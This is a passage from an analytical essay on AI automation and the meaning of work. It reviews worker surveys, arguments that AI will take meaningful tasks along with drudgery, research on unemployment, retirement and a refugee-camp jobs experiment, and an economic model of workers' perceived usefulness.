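The two papers measure different things, so their conclusions don't necessarily conflict. Ghia and colleagues measured what workers wish for, and their paper suggests that AI could free workers from meaningless tasks. The paper by Ranjit and colleagues, which suggests that AI may take the enjoyable tasks, measured what inventors have been working on. For example, an art director may want to hand over expense claims and keep page layouts, while software companies work on automating page layouts.

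*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) measured both whether workers want AI agents to take over particular tasks and whether the agents can do them. Between January and May 2025, 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations rated how much they wanted tasks from their jobs automated, 844 tasks in all, answering the same question that Ghia's team later used. Before answering, they had to consider whether they enjoyed the task and whether losing it might threaten their job. Separately, 52 AI experts rated how well current agents could do each task.

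How much workers wanted to lose a task was barely related to how well AI could do it. The rank correlation was 0.17, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect match. AI in early 2025 was therefore only slightly better at the tasks workers wanted to lose than at those they wanted to keep.

Workers favoured automating 46.1 per cent of tasks, meaning that they rated these above 3 on average. Only 7 per cent of tasks averaged 4 or more, and only 6 per cent averaged 2 or less. Of the responses that were at least moderately in favour, 69 per cent gave freeing up time for more valuable work as a reason, and 47 per cent mentioned repetition. Workers were less willing to hand over tasks they enjoyed, though the correlation was again weak, at −0.28.

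In arts, design and media, workers favoured automation for only 17.1 per cent of tasks. One worker wanted AI to make the workflow less repetitive and tedious, but added, "No content creation." This is Maciejewska's complaint applied to office work, and it suggests she spoke for many people in her line of work, though not for office workers in general.

Shao and colleagues sorted the tasks into four zones:

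| | Agents are capable | Agents are not yet capable |
|---|---|---|
| Workers want automation | "Green light": use agents now | "R&D opportunity": worth developing |
| Workers don't want it | "Red light": take care | "Low priority": leave for later |

They then matched these tasks to companies backed by Y Combinator, an American investor in start-ups. Of the matches, 41 per cent were in the two zones where workers don't want automation. Shao and colleagues call this a critical mismatch, but the number of companies per task did not differ significantly between the zones. Start-ups therefore seem to have been largely indifferent to what workers wanted, rather than drawn to the tasks workers value. Most of the matched tasks were in software and business analysis. Academic papers on agents focused more on tasks that workers want automated and that agents can't yet do, but they also concentrated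 on computing and engineering.

Workers and experts also disagreed about how involved people should stay. Workers wanted more human involvement than experts thought necessary for 47.5 per cent of tasks, and the two groups agreed on only 27 per cent. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with the AI. Editors were the only occupational group who thought most of their tasks should depend on continuous human involvement.

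Developers and workers differ even over how the AI should behave. Ranjit and colleagues surveyed 197 developers and, separately, workers, and found that the developers wanted to build polite systems while the workers wanted straightforward ones. A production engineer looking up a fault, for example, needs a short checklist and finds courteous paragraphs a nuisance.

### What people hand over when they can choose

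Workers may not delegate the tasks they say they would. Shao and colleagues compared their survey with records of how people used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26 per cent of use. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people work in those occupations, because a small occupation would account for little use even if everyone in it used Claude often. The records also come from early adopters, before most people had access to capable agents.

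Anthropic's usage data, which Shao and colleagues cite, show that at about the same time, at least some workers in 36 per cent of occupations were using AI for a quarter or more of their tasks. The data don't show whether those workers had handed over the tasks they disliked.

Better evidence comes from studies of people who received an AI tool and could decide how to use it. The office workers in the Copilot experiment spent less time on email. The software engineers Vella and Blincoe surveyed wrote less code, and most of what they stopped writing was routine. Both groups chose to give up something close to drudgery, as the task premise predicts. But these were early tools that needed a person to direct them, and the workers kept the more interesting work partly because the AI couldn't yet do it.

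### A machine that can do the drudgery can do the rest

Borretti thinks this protection is temporary. He argues that "drudgery" and "meaningful work" are "in the same complexity class", a computer science term for problems that demand comparable resources from a computer. He means that the technology that automates one kind of work will automate the other. Earlier machines could not do tasks for which nobody could write down a procedure, and general AI would remove that limit. If all tasks were arranged on a graph by complexity, he argues, no line would separate drudgery below from meaningful work above.

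An AI that can do all of an insurance claims clerk's job plausibly has most of what it needs to start on a historian's or a lawyer's. Ordinary software has long been able to add up the figures on a claim form, but a person still has to read a rambling letter, work out what happened, notice that a date is missing and write a tactful reply. A clerk may find the four-hundredth such letter unbearable, yet answering it requires understanding a confused account and writing clearly, which historians and lawyers also do.

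The strongest reason to doubt that the argument from earlier machines extends to AI is that a general AI usually gets better at interesting office tasks as it gets better at dull ones. An excavator that digs better than any labourer is no closer to cooking or teaching, so improvements in digging never threatened those jobs.

Recent experience mostly supports him. In early 2025, the experts in Shao's study thought that mathematicians and aerospace engineers were the only occupations whose work mainly required continuous human involvement. By August 2026, Borretti was writing that mathematicians were going through what software engineers had gone through a year earlier, and that most of them hated it. His graph would also predict the low correlation between what workers want to lose and what AI can do.

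But the evidence doesn't show AI taking over all tasks at once. AI could write a passable short story well before it could load a dishwasher, so people have kept a good deal of drudgery longer than some meaningful work. The study by Ranjit and colleagues suggests another boundary, between tasks that depend on relationships and tasks that don't. Borretti allows for this boundary, since he expects people to keep some jobs in which having a human face is part of the service, such as podcasting or taking the blame when something goes wrong. He also takes his definition of general AI from OpenAI's charter, which refers to outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". That definition allows for some work that AI doesn't do better than humans, but it doesn't specify whether that work will be pleasant.

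### Whether buyers care who did the work

People don't have to use a machine just because it can do a task. They bake bread at home even though factories make it more cheaply. Borretti replies that people find their own work meaningful but care only about the results of everyone else's. He says he enjoys designing software, but his users just want software that works. If everyone on Earth named the jobs they would like to see automated, the combined list would include every job.

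That list is weaker evidence than it seems. A job is on the list if even one person would rather not deal with whoever does it, but the job disappears only if enough customers feel the same. If nine in ten listeners switched to AI podcasts, human podcasters would have a much smaller audience, but some would still make a living.

Borretti puts the choice in the form of an equation. A buyer scores each option x by adding up its features, each multiplied by how much the buyer cares about it:

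u(x) = Σ αₐ xₐ

Here xₐ is how much the option has of feature a (such as cheapness, speed or human involvement), and αₐ is the weight the buyer gives that feature. He argues that people will get more expensive while AI gets cheaper and better, until only a buyer with an extreme preference for humans would choose a human.

Suppose a human tutor charges $60 an hour and an AI tutor that teaches equally well costs $10. A parent will choose the human if having a person there is worth more than $50 an hour to them. If the AI's price falls to $1, that threshold rises to $59. Further price cuts hardly matter, because the gap can't exceed the $60 that the human charges.

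Quality has no such ceiling. If the AI becomes a much better teacher, an improvement the parent values at $100 an hour, the human presence must be worth more than $159. Rising wages would also widen the gap, though they would leave some parents with more to spend. The equation therefore supports Borretti for work in which buyers can recognise quality and want as much of it as possible, such as software or medical diagnosis. It supports him less where the human is a large part of what people are buying, as in chess, where people still watch humans play even though programs have been far stronger than any person for decades.

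Borretti's own evidence about what buyers want is thin. He says that a ride in a Waymo, a driverless taxi, is "a thousand times better" than an Uber because there is no driver, even though it is slower and costs more. Many passengers may agree, but their preference for a silent taxi is weak evidence of what people want from a teacher or a novelist. Borretti concedes that nobody can yet answer the empirical question of whether audiences would abandon human artists.

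### Who chooses what to automate

Office workers seldom get to choose which of their tasks are automated, whereas a person who hates washing up can buy a dishwasher and go on cooking. Ranjit and colleagues write that managers, vendors and technical teams usually decide which tasks to expose to AI and how far to automate them, before workers can consent. Developers may also have commercial reasons to target the tasks people value most.

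A manager buying software has a reason to consider how many paid hours a task takes, whether or not anyone enjoys it. Suppose an analyst who costs her firm $50 an hour spends three hours a week on compliance forms, which she hates, and fifteen hours drafting reports, which she likes. One tool would halve her time on forms, and another would halve her drafting time. Each costs $100 a week. The forms tool would save the firm $75 a week in her time, less than its price, while the drafting tool would save $375.

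| Tool | Hours saved a week | Value to the firm | Gain after paying $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance forms | 1.5 | $75 | −$25 |
| Drafting reports | 7.5 | $375 | $275 |

The analyst would choose the first tool, but her firm would buy the second. The firm and the seller don't consider whether she enjoys a task unless she would quit over losing it or accept lower pay to keep it.

If Borretti is right about general AI, one subscription will cover both tasks. The firm would then automate the forms as well, since doing so would cost almost nothing extra, and the analyst would be rid of them. But automating the drafting would cost almost nothing too. Because a general tool wouldn't limit what a manager can hand over, as a narrow one does, someone would have to set that limit.

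Buyers and workers sometimes want the same thing. In Shao's survey, most workers who favoured automation wanted more time for valuable work, and their employers presumably want that too. Boredom also costs a firm money if it makes people careless or likely to leave. Buyers and workers are most likely to agree on automating a tedious task that takes up many hours, such as writing claims letters, and most likely to disagree when the enjoyable part of a job is also the expensive part.

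Ranjit and colleagues propose ways to give workers more influence. Software could let people mark a stage of a task with "I want to do this part myself", or hold back the AI's suggestions until they have made a rough sketch. The experiments suggest that delaying the suggestions would help, because people who drafted first kept their sense of ownership. Employers could also consult staff about which tasks to automate, bargain with unions over it, and give workers' representatives access to information about how the systems work.

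None of this would have fully satisfied Maciejewska. As a writer, she can already keep the work she loves by refusing to let AI write her books, but she can't control whether publishers and readers will pay for them when AI-written ones cost almost nothing. An employer who lets staff keep their favourite tasks has a similar problem, because competitors can automate those tasks and charge less. As in Russell's pin factory, the considerate firm is at a disadvantage unless its customers will pay extra for human work or an agreement binds its rivals as well.

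## What people get from a job besides pay, and whether they can get it elsewhere

If readers stop paying for Joanna Maciejewska's books, she can still write them. But she might lose her deadlines, her editor and the knowledge that strangers want to read her work. According to the meaning premise, she can find all of these elsewhere.

Many people worry that they couldn't find elsewhere what a job gives them besides pay. *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports that Americans fear AI will strip work of much of its meaning. How justified this fear is depends on what people get from a job and how easily they can replace it.

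### Two lists of what a job provides

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda began studying unemployment in an Austrian village in the early 1930s and was still writing about it fifty years later. People take jobs to earn money, she argued, but a job also gives them five things that few have in mind when they apply. The philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog drew up a list of four in 2016, as Scripter (2026) recounts in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*

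| Jahoda | Gheaus and Herzog |
|---|---|
| A timetable for the day and week | |
| Regular activity | |
| Contact with people outside the family | Community |
| A part in a shared purpose | Contribution to society |
| Standing and identity | Recognition |
| | Excellence |

Even a dull job with a bad boss provides a timetable and a reason to leave the house, so Jahoda's list helps explain why people might miss work they never liked. Fewer jobs give people a chance to become excellent at something. Someone who processes the same form all day has little such chance, and so would lose less by Gheaus and Herzog's standard than a surgeon or a joiner would.

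Everything on both lists exists outside paid work. A choir rehearses every Tuesday, a parent of small children is never short of activity, and a volunteer firefighter has standing in the town. Jahoda knew this, but she thought jobs were unusual in supplying all five things together, to people who have to turn up because they need the wage. Unemployed people can make their own timetable and find their own company, but she believed that doing so every day, without help, took enormous effort.

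### How many workers say they get these things

Susskind (2023), in *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI*, finds that workers agree far less about whether work gives life meaning than economists' public remarks suggest. In a survey of seventeen advanced economies, only 25 per cent of adults mentioned their occupation or career when asked what gives their life meaning, though it was among the three most common answers in twelve of those countries. In American surveys, about half of workers say they get a sense of identity from their job, and almost 70 per cent are either not engaged in their work or actively disengaged from it.

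These figures count against what Plough's *Work Worth Saving* calls "work universalism", the belief that all work has some merit in common, whatever it achieves. But someone who would badly miss their colleagues may still answer "my children" when a pollster asks about the meaning of life, so the figures don't show that most people would lose nothing if their jobs disappeared.

More people mention something besides money when researchers ask about the job itself. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. The research group More in Common ran the survey, with support from Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works. Jacobs sorted workers by their main motivation. A third valued the work for its own sake, because it gave them purpose, learning or a sense of contributing. Another 23 per cent mainly valued the company, 17 per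 cent the recognition and prestige, and 26 per cent the pay and benefits.

The proportions hardly varied with income or between white-collar and blue-collar workers. In the European survey, labourers were several times more likely than office professionals to call their work useless. Both findings can be true, because a labourer can doubt that a road is needed and still like the people he builds it with. Together, the surveys suggest that most workers value something in their job besides pay, but far fewer see the job as one of the main sources of meaning in their life.

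### After a job loss

Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, a village where a flax mill closed at the start of the Depression. By 1932, three-quarters of the families had nobody in work. The researchers found that people had more time but did less with it. They borrowed fewer library books, dropped out of political parties and stopped going to cultural events, and the men walked more slowly down the street. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) quotes a woman who longed to return to the factory, and not only for the wages. She said "one isn't really alive" when shut in at home alone.

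Wilde and Russell expected people with free time to read, make things and take an interest in the world. The people of Marienthal had free time, but they were also very poor, and hunger and worry could explain much of their apathy.

Later researchers tried to separate the effect of losing a job from the effect of losing its pay by questioning the same people year after year. Suppose a man's satisfaction with life falls from 7 to 6 out of 10 when he loses his job, and that an equal loss of income usually lowers satisfaction by 0.2 points among people in work. The other 0.8 points must come from something besides the money he has lost so far. In 1998 the economists Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann made this kind of comparison for German men and found that lost income explained only a small part of the fall. Susskind reports that reviews of the research generally agree, though he warns that many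 of the studies use weak methods. Men in the German data also showed little sign of getting used to unemployment, whereas people largely recovered from divorce and bereavement.

Some of the distress of unemployment that lost income doesn't explain comes from fear about next year's income, which a secure payment might relieve, and from the strain of applying for jobs and hearing nothing. Estimates of this unexplained distress therefore set an upper limit on how much people suffer from losing a timetable, colleagues and the other things on Jahoda's list.

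The unemployed also don't seem to feel worse over the course of a day. Andreas Knabe and three other economists asked Germans with and without jobs how they had felt during each activity of the previous day. The unemployed were much less satisfied when they judged their lives as a whole, and they enjoyed the same activities a little less. But while others worked, they did things people enjoy more, so their average mood over the day was about the same. This is what we would expect from the task premise if most jobs are mildly unpleasant to do.

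### Jobs and cash in a refugee camp

People who lose their jobs may differ from those who keep them in ways that also affect their happiness. Hussam and colleagues avoided this problem by handing out jobs and money at random in refugee camps in Bangladesh. The participants were Rohingya refugees from Myanmar, who cannot legally take formal jobs in Bangladesh. Only 11 per cent had worked in the previous month, and 78 per cent screened positive for depression.

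The 745 participants, aged 18 to 45 and about a third of them women, lived in 149 blocks of the camps. Everyone in a block received the same offer for eight weeks:

| Group | Blocks | Weekly payment | What they did for it | Change in wellbeing compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 33 | 50 taka ($0.60) | Answered a five-minute survey | |
| Cash | 33 | 450 taka ($5.30) | Answered the same survey | +0.06, not statistically significant |
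| Work | 83 | About 450 taka | The survey, and three days' work on average | +0.21 |

The job was to walk round the block four times a day and record on a picture sheet what fifteen neighbours were doing. It took about two and a half hours each working day. The wellbeing index combined measures of depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, sense of control over events and sense of stability.

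Workers improved on all seven measures. Their depression scores fell by 0.24 standard deviations compared with the control group, while a year of weekly counselling for Rohingya mothers in the same camps had reduced them by 0.15. The cash was enough to at least double what the refugees could consume in a week, but the only measure it clearly improved was satisfaction with life. At the end, 69 per cent of the workers said they would work another week without pay. About three-quarters of those, or roughly half of all the workers, would do so even if they had to turn down 200 taka for an easier activity.

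This is strong evidence that a job can do people good in ways that its pay does not, but the researchers are less sure why. They found little sign that social contact or serving the community made the difference, and the workers spent the rest of their day much as before. The clearest change was that workers felt more valuable to their families. People in the cash group brought home just as much money, so the feeling apparently came from having earned it. But the researchers didn't vary these features of the job separately, so they treat the explanation as tentative.

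The camp job also bears on the argument about the canal dug to keep people busy. The researchers invented the job to study employment, and it still did the workers good. But the researchers had told them that aid organisations needed better information about life in the camps, so the workers had no reason to think the task was contrived.

It is unclear whether the refugees could have got the same benefit without a job, because the alternative to work in the camps was mostly enforced idleness and no group did the same task unpaid. The workers were willing to continue without pay, which suggests that an unpaid task might have helped too. But they were also proud of providing for their families, which suggests that an unpaid task would have helped less than a paid one. Hussam and colleagues warn against applying the result to other places or to harder jobs. In the first version of *The Psychosocial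 Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2021) also reported that the benefits were concentrated among men.

### People who can afford not to work

The refugees and the people of Marienthal had no choice about being idle. A job's value to people is easier to see among those who could live without one.

In his survey, Jacobs asked workers how large a guaranteed income they would need to leave their job. Most would leave for an income equal to their current salary, but 20 per cent would stay even if offered 120 per cent of it. That share was 21 per cent among low earners, 18 per cent among middle earners and 22 per cent among high earners. Jacobs concludes that a basic income might be necessary if AI takes many jobs, but might still not make up for what people lose.

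Jacobs's figures support that conclusion for perhaps one worker in five. For the rest, attachment to the job looks modest. The typical worker who valued the job for its own sake wanted 80 per cent of salary to leave, compared with 70 per cent for the typical worker who was in it for the pay. After Jacobs adjusted for income, occupation and country, the average gap shrank to about two percentage points, or five to six when he accounted for people who refused every offer. On a salary of $50,000, two points is $1,000 a year. People who valued more than the pay were also more likely to say they would volunteer or do something similar if they could no longer do their present job, so they at least expect to find a substitute.

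Lottery winners have to decide whether to keep working, not just say what they would do with a guaranteed income. In 2004 Richard Arvey and two other management researchers reported that about 85 per cent of 117 winners in Ohio had kept working. A much larger study of Swedish lottery players, by David Cesarini and other economists, found that the winners reduced their annual earnings by only about 1 per cent of the prize, or about $1,000 a year for someone who won $100,000.

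Few prizes are large enough to replace a salary for life, so winners' decisions to keep working may be weaker evidence than they seem that people want to work for reasons other than money. A 35-year-old who wins $100,000 still needs a job. Winners who stay also know they can leave whenever they like, which may make the same job more pleasant.

Retirement gives people an income and free time. In 2021 the psychologist Ayse Yemiscigil and two colleagues studied how it affects Americans' sense of purpose. Retired people tend to report less purpose than workers, but that may be because people who feel aimless or ill retire sooner. The researchers therefore based their estimates on the ages at which Americans qualify for public pensions, when many people stop work however they feel. They found that retirement increased people's sense of purpose, mainly among poorer people who left jobs they disliked.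 This is some of the best evidence for the meaning premise, and it concerns the kind of jobs the liberation argument is about.

The economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that unemployed Germans became clearly more satisfied with their lives once they counted as retired, although little else about their daily lives had changed. People don't expect pensioners to have jobs, so much of the earlier unhappiness probably came from how others saw them and how they saw themselves.

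People may also need much less paid work than most of them do. The sociologist Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues analysed surveys that followed more than 70,000 British adults between 2009 and 2018. When people without a job started working up to eight hours a week, their risk of poor mental health fell by about 30 per cent on average, and longer hours brought no clear further benefit. Keynes guessed that three hours a day would satisfy people's need for work, and this result suggests that even less is enough. The refugees' job, which took seven or eight hours a week, is consistent with that. But people who work such short hours are often students, parents or semi-retired people who have chosen to do so. Some probably also found a job because their health was already improving.

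Gabriel (2026), in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, reviews research on the unemployed, retirees, lottery winners and financially dependent spouses in rich countries, China, India and the Gulf states. He identifies three things that decide how people fare without work: whether they chose it, whether they have other sources of what a job provides, and the society around them, including its safety net and its attitude to work. Applied to the groups described here, choice, income and company look roughly like this:

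| Group | Did they choose their situation? | Do they have a secure income? | Are most people around them in the same position? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people | Rarely | No | No |
| Refugees in the camps | No | Only basic rations | Yes |
| Lottery winners who stop work | Yes | Yes, if the prize is large | No |
| Retirees | Usually | Usually | Yes, at their age |
| People who work one day a week | Often | Often, from a partner or a pension | No |
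| Office workers displaced by AI | No | Depends on policy | Depends on how many jobs go |

People who hope for a good life after jobs usually imagine that machines will replace workers whether or not they want to stop, that everyone will have an income, and that nearly everyone will be in the same position. No group in these studies met all three conditions. Retirees come closest, but most of them expected to stop work and had decades to get used to the idea.

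### A life without jobs, and the people caught halfway

John Danaher expects AI to take the satisfying parts out of many jobs, and he has also argued that most people would be better off without a job. He defines work as using a skill for economic reward. Under that definition, a job isn't the only place to achieve excellence, contribute to society, find company or win respect, and people already do all of these in hobbies and voluntary work. He thinks their jobs leave them too little time to do more of it. Jobs also have faults that leisure lacks, such as hierarchy and limited freedom. If machines did the economically necessary work, people could have the same benefits without those faults.

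Susskind uses history to argue that the link between work and meaning depends on the time, place, person and job. In ancient Thebes, nobody who had been in trade within the past ten years could hold office. Aristotle thought that citizens should not live as artisans or traders. People find meaning in jobs now partly because they spend so much of their lives in them, and Susskind suggests that in a society without jobs they might find it in whatever they did instead.

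Collier offers eighteenth-century aristocrats as another case. They didn't work for pay or look to work for meaning, and they got land and lucrative positions through their connections. But they had substitutes for most of what Jahoda listed. The court kept them busy and gave them company, and their rank gave them standing whatever they did. A laid-off claims clerk has none of these substitutes, and would be living among people who still had jobs.

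Scripter has people like the clerk in mind. He grants that people in some future society might live well without jobs, but asks what happens to those who lose theirs before that society exists. Other sources of meaning exist, but a particular person may be unable to draw on them, which Scripter calls the "accessibility problem."

The benefits of a job are hard to replace partly because of how society is organised. An engineer can't build a bridge without the colleagues, equipment and organisation that come with a job. In a society that treats a career as proof of merit, people who lose their jobs may also see themselves as failures. Scripter cites the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who argue that job losses have done more damage to working-class Americans because churches, unions and family life had already weakened.

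The rest of the problem comes from each person's history. Scripter draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams's idea of "ground projects", the undertakings that give someone a reason to go on living. People build them up over many years and can't replace them just by deciding to. A truck driver who has built his life around driving may agree that music is worthwhile and still get nothing out of it. Scripter calls the sudden loss of a source of meaning a "meaning whack", and the disappearance of a whole kind of source, such as a trade, a "meaning wipe". If self-driving trucks spread quickly, the driver would suffer both, because he couldn't move to another trucking company.

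Scripter borrows an argument from the philosopher Harvey Lederman that AI differs from earlier household machines in the speed of the changes it brings. People adjusted to the washing machine, the dishwasher and the air conditioner one at a time over a lifetime. Adjusting to a century of such changes in five years would be much harder. If AI does bring changes that fast, that would be a reason to doubt the extension premise.

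Scripter relies on philosophical argument and examples, and doesn't estimate how many people would be unable to adapt. The evidence supports his point about society better than his point about personal history. Many retirees gain a sense of purpose when they leave work, even after forty years of building an identity around their jobs. When the unemployed Germans reached retirement, their past was the same and their daily life changed little, but they felt better because their position in society had changed. People with a strong vocation may well be different, and an average for all retirees could easily hide that difference. They are probably common among the fifth of workers in Jacobs's survey who would refuse any offer to leave.

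The evidence from the refugee camps casts doubt on Susskind's hope. Almost nobody there had a job, so being without one was normal, and most people had fled Myanmar about two years earlier. A small job still did them a great deal of good. This may reflect confinement, poverty and trauma more than any lasting need for paid work. In Britain, the economist Andrew Clark found that unemployed men were less unhappy where unemployment was higher, as Susskind would expect. But the evidence from the camps suggests that people don't automatically find other things to live for when jobs disappear.

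### Learning to use free time

*What Will We Do?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines four popular ideas of how people will live after automation: making art, contemplating, caring for one another and playing games. It argues that all four assume anyone with enough free time can take up these activities seriously. In its view, people first need "formation", meaning years of practice in a community that has high standards and passes on its skills.

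Most of its evidence concerns how few people pursue an interest in depth. More than half of American adults do something artistic, but only 2 per cent centre their lives on it. The share of adults who had read a book for pleasure in the past year fell from 61 per cent in 1992 to 48.5 per cent in 2022. In 2023, 14 per cent of 13-year-olds read for fun almost every day, about half the share in 2012.

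These figures describe people who have jobs or go to school, so they can't show what the same people would do with more time. Retirees are a better test, and the results are mixed. Americans over 65 watch more than four hours of television a day, which is roughly what one would expect from the essay's argument. Yet people who stopped work because they had reached pension age reported more purpose in life, apparently without having to become artists or philosophers. One reader of the essay made a similar objection, asking "What if I don't want to be excellent?" That reader would miss out on one of the four goods on Gheaus and Herzog's list, but a weekly card game and a grandchild to collect from school might provide most of what a job did on Jahoda's.

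The essay also claims that people are formed early in life, so adults whom machines displace over the next twenty years will be too old to change much. It cites research in which people's attitudes to reading in late adolescence explained a third of the differences in how much they read forty years later. That is a strong link for such a long gap, but other things account for the remaining two-thirds, including what happened to people as adults. Keynes also thought that people would have to learn to live with leisure, but he expected them to get better at it with practice.

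The essay's writer, who runs an educational organisation in New Mexico, concedes in a comment below it that formation is hard to provide on a large scale. It is harder for a government to find a good teacher or master craftsman for everyone who needs one than to send everyone a payment.

The objection to games is harder to answer. Danaher has suggested that people without jobs could flourish in games and virtual worlds, where they would find challenges, company and clear goals. The essay answers with the example of a warehouse manager, whose work matters because real trucks have to arrive and other people's livelihoods depend on it. A perfect simulation would give him the same feeling of mastery, but nobody would go without anything if he failed. Games can provide a timetable, company, recognition and excellence, as chess clubs and football leagues show, but not much of what Gheaus and Herzog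 call contribution. If machines met every practical need, few other activities could provide it either.

### Offering jobs as well as money

Susskind points out that a society without enough jobs would have to give people an income and help them find meaning. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, addresses only the first need. A job guarantee, under which the state offers work to anyone who wants it, is meant to address both. He thinks people often choose between these policies based on an unstated belief about the meaning premise. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, doubts that people could find purpose in redistributed money, however much they received.

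Many liberal philosophers believe that the state shouldn't favour one idea of a good life over another, and a job guarantee seems to favour a life that includes work. John Rawls wrote that people want meaningful work, but he didn't include it among the basic goods that a just society must distribute. Susskind replies that this neutrality assumes there are enough jobs for people to choose from. If the jobs run out, a government that offers only money also favours one idea of a good life, because people who want to work won't be able to.

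If Kamerāde's result also holds for people who haven't chosen short hours, such a government wouldn't need to find everyone a full-time job. Five people could share one forty-hour post and each get most of the mental health benefit, much as Keynes proposed spreading the remaining work thinly. Nobody has tested whether they would still benefit if they knew the state had created the job for their sake. The refugees' case doesn't answer this, because they believed that somebody needed their picture sheets.

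## Status and the sense of being needed

The refugees in Bangladesh thought aid organisations needed their picture sheets, and earning money made them feel more valuable to their families. Usefulness and other people's respect are separate benefits, and AI could take away one and leave the other. They are easy to confuse because jobs often supply both.

Suppose a hospital interpreter is the only person on the night shift who speaks Bengali. She finds her work worthwhile because it helps patients understand their doctors, and the doctors respect her for it. She is also needed, because nobody else there could do it. If the hospital then gave every doctor an app that interpreted just as well, while keeping her on, the patients would still understand and the doctors might respect her as much as ever, but nobody would be worse off if she stayed home one night.

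Usefulness, respect and being needed don't always go together in ordinary jobs either. Refuse collectors do work that everybody needs but get little respect for it. A lifeguard who shares a quiet beach with four others has a useful and respected job, though the other four could manage without him.

### Why retirement cheers up the unemployed

Neighbours will think differently of an unemployed man of 60 and a pensioner of 66, even if both spend the morning in the garden. The best evidence that this matters is that unemployed Germans reported greater satisfaction when they reached retirement, though little else about their days had changed. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, attribute the gain to a social norm that able-bodied adults of working age should have a job, which unemployed people no longer break once they retire.

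Hetschko and colleagues used German survey data from 1984 to 2009 to follow people from working life into retirement. When unemployed people retired, their satisfaction rose by around 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The journalist Catherine Rampell, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014), put that at about twice the gain newlyweds experience. People who retired from a job felt no better or worse on average.

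Two further results support the explanation. Hetschko and colleagues report that the gain was even larger among people whose retirement had an outside cause, so it is unlikely to come from people choosing to retire once they had begun to feel better. The gain was also larger for men, whom others probably judge more harshly for not having a job. But retirement also ends the cycle of applying for jobs and hearing nothing, and Rampell suggests that hope itself keeps the unemployed unhappy. The researchers controlled for changes in other life circumstances, but the relief of giving up the search is hard to control for. They claim only that lost identity explains the harm of unemployment "at least to some extent", which seems about right.

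If disapproval is part of the harm, joblessness should hurt less where it is common. Andrew Clark found this pattern in British data, both across regions and within households, where unemployed men were less unhappy if their partner or someone else at home was also out of work. In 2004 the economists Alois Stutzer and Rafael Lalive measured disapproval more directly, using a 1997 Swiss referendum on cutting unemployment benefits. In communities where more people had voted for the cut, the unemployed were less satisfied with their lives. They also found jobs faster, so disapproval seems to push people back to work as well as making them unhappy.

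### When being busy became impressive

In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the economist Thorstein Veblen wrote that gentlemen showed their rank by conspicuously doing no useful work. In 2017 the marketing researchers Silvia Bellezza, Neeru Paharia and Anat Keinan found nearly the opposite among Americans. In one experiment, participants read about a 35-year-old man who either worked long hours or led a life of leisure. Americans gave the busy man higher status, while Italians gave higher status to the man of leisure.

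Bellezza and her colleagues think that Americans take a full calendar as a sign that someone has scarce abilities and is in demand. Being busy raised a person's status more in the eyes of participants who believed that hard work allows anyone to rise. The participants were making quick judgements about a fictional stranger, and people may judge their actual neighbours on much more. But if the explanation is right, much of the prestige of being busy comes from seeming to be needed. An executive with a full calendar might not impress anyone if everyone knows AI could do the work.

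Together, these studies give some hope to people who expect a good life after jobs. What counts as impressive or shameful has changed before and differs between countries now. A country where machines did most of the work might come to see a jobless woman of 40 much as Germans see a pensioner. Nobody knows how long that would take, and the first people to lose their jobs would still be judged by the old norm.

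The hope has a limit, because rank is relative. If a hundred people rank themselves by skill at the lute instead of job title, somebody still comes last. For the same reason, AI can't lower everybody's rank at once. If it makes actuaries less admired, it makes nurses relatively more so. The liberation argument therefore can't promise everyone higher standing, but it could reasonably promise that, if norms change, nobody need feel ashamed of having no job.

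Teslo (2026), in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, argues that the fear of losing work to AI is largely a fear of losing one's social role. In an Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, 64 per cent were worried about job loss from AI. In another poll, on how the country should respond to AI, Americans overwhelmingly preferred creating good-paying jobs to providing direct income support. That fits Teslo's reading, but respondents may also have had financial reasons, since a good-paying job probably pays more than the support would, and a later government could cut the support. The poll would be better evidence for Teslo's reading if respondents had been told to assume the same income for life either way.

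### A machine that nobody switches on

People can also lose the sense of being needed while they keep their job, pay and title. In The Straits Times' *Why AI’s gains could come with a burnout cost* (2026), Jennifer Jordan recalls an executive in a class she was teaching who sometimes wondered why he bothered going to work. Machines were taking on more of the tasks that had once defined his job, and although he was not exhausted, he could no longer see where he fitted in.

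The economist Joshua Gans models this kind of loss mathematically in *Replaceable but Employed* (2026). In his model, workers care about producing something useful and also about the difference their own performance makes. They judge that difference by comparing what they produce with what would have existed without them. Gans calls this alternative the "perceived fallback", according to *AI Takes the Meaning First* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog post on the model. Before there is a machine, the fallback may be a clumsier process, a less able colleague or nothing at all. Once people believe that a machine can do the task, the fallback is nearly as good as the worker's own output. The output is as useful as ever, but the worker's contribution to it has shrunk, even if the firm never buys the machine.

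For example, suppose a worker's best alternative is worth 100 a day to her, counting pay and all other benefits. Her present job gives her meaning worth 10 a day from producing something useful and 20 from making a difference. She will do it for as little as 70 a day, because 70 + 10 + 20 = 100. A machine could do the same task, but it costs 80 a day to supply, so her firm has no reason to use it. Then the developer shows publicly that the machine works.

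| Illustrative values per day | Before the demonstration | After the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's best alternative | 100 | 100 |
| Meaning from useful output | 10 | 10 |
| Meaning from making a difference | 20 | 0 |
| Lowest wage she will accept | 70 | 90 |
| Cost of supplying the machine | 80 | 80 |
| Cheaper way to do the task | Worker | Machine |

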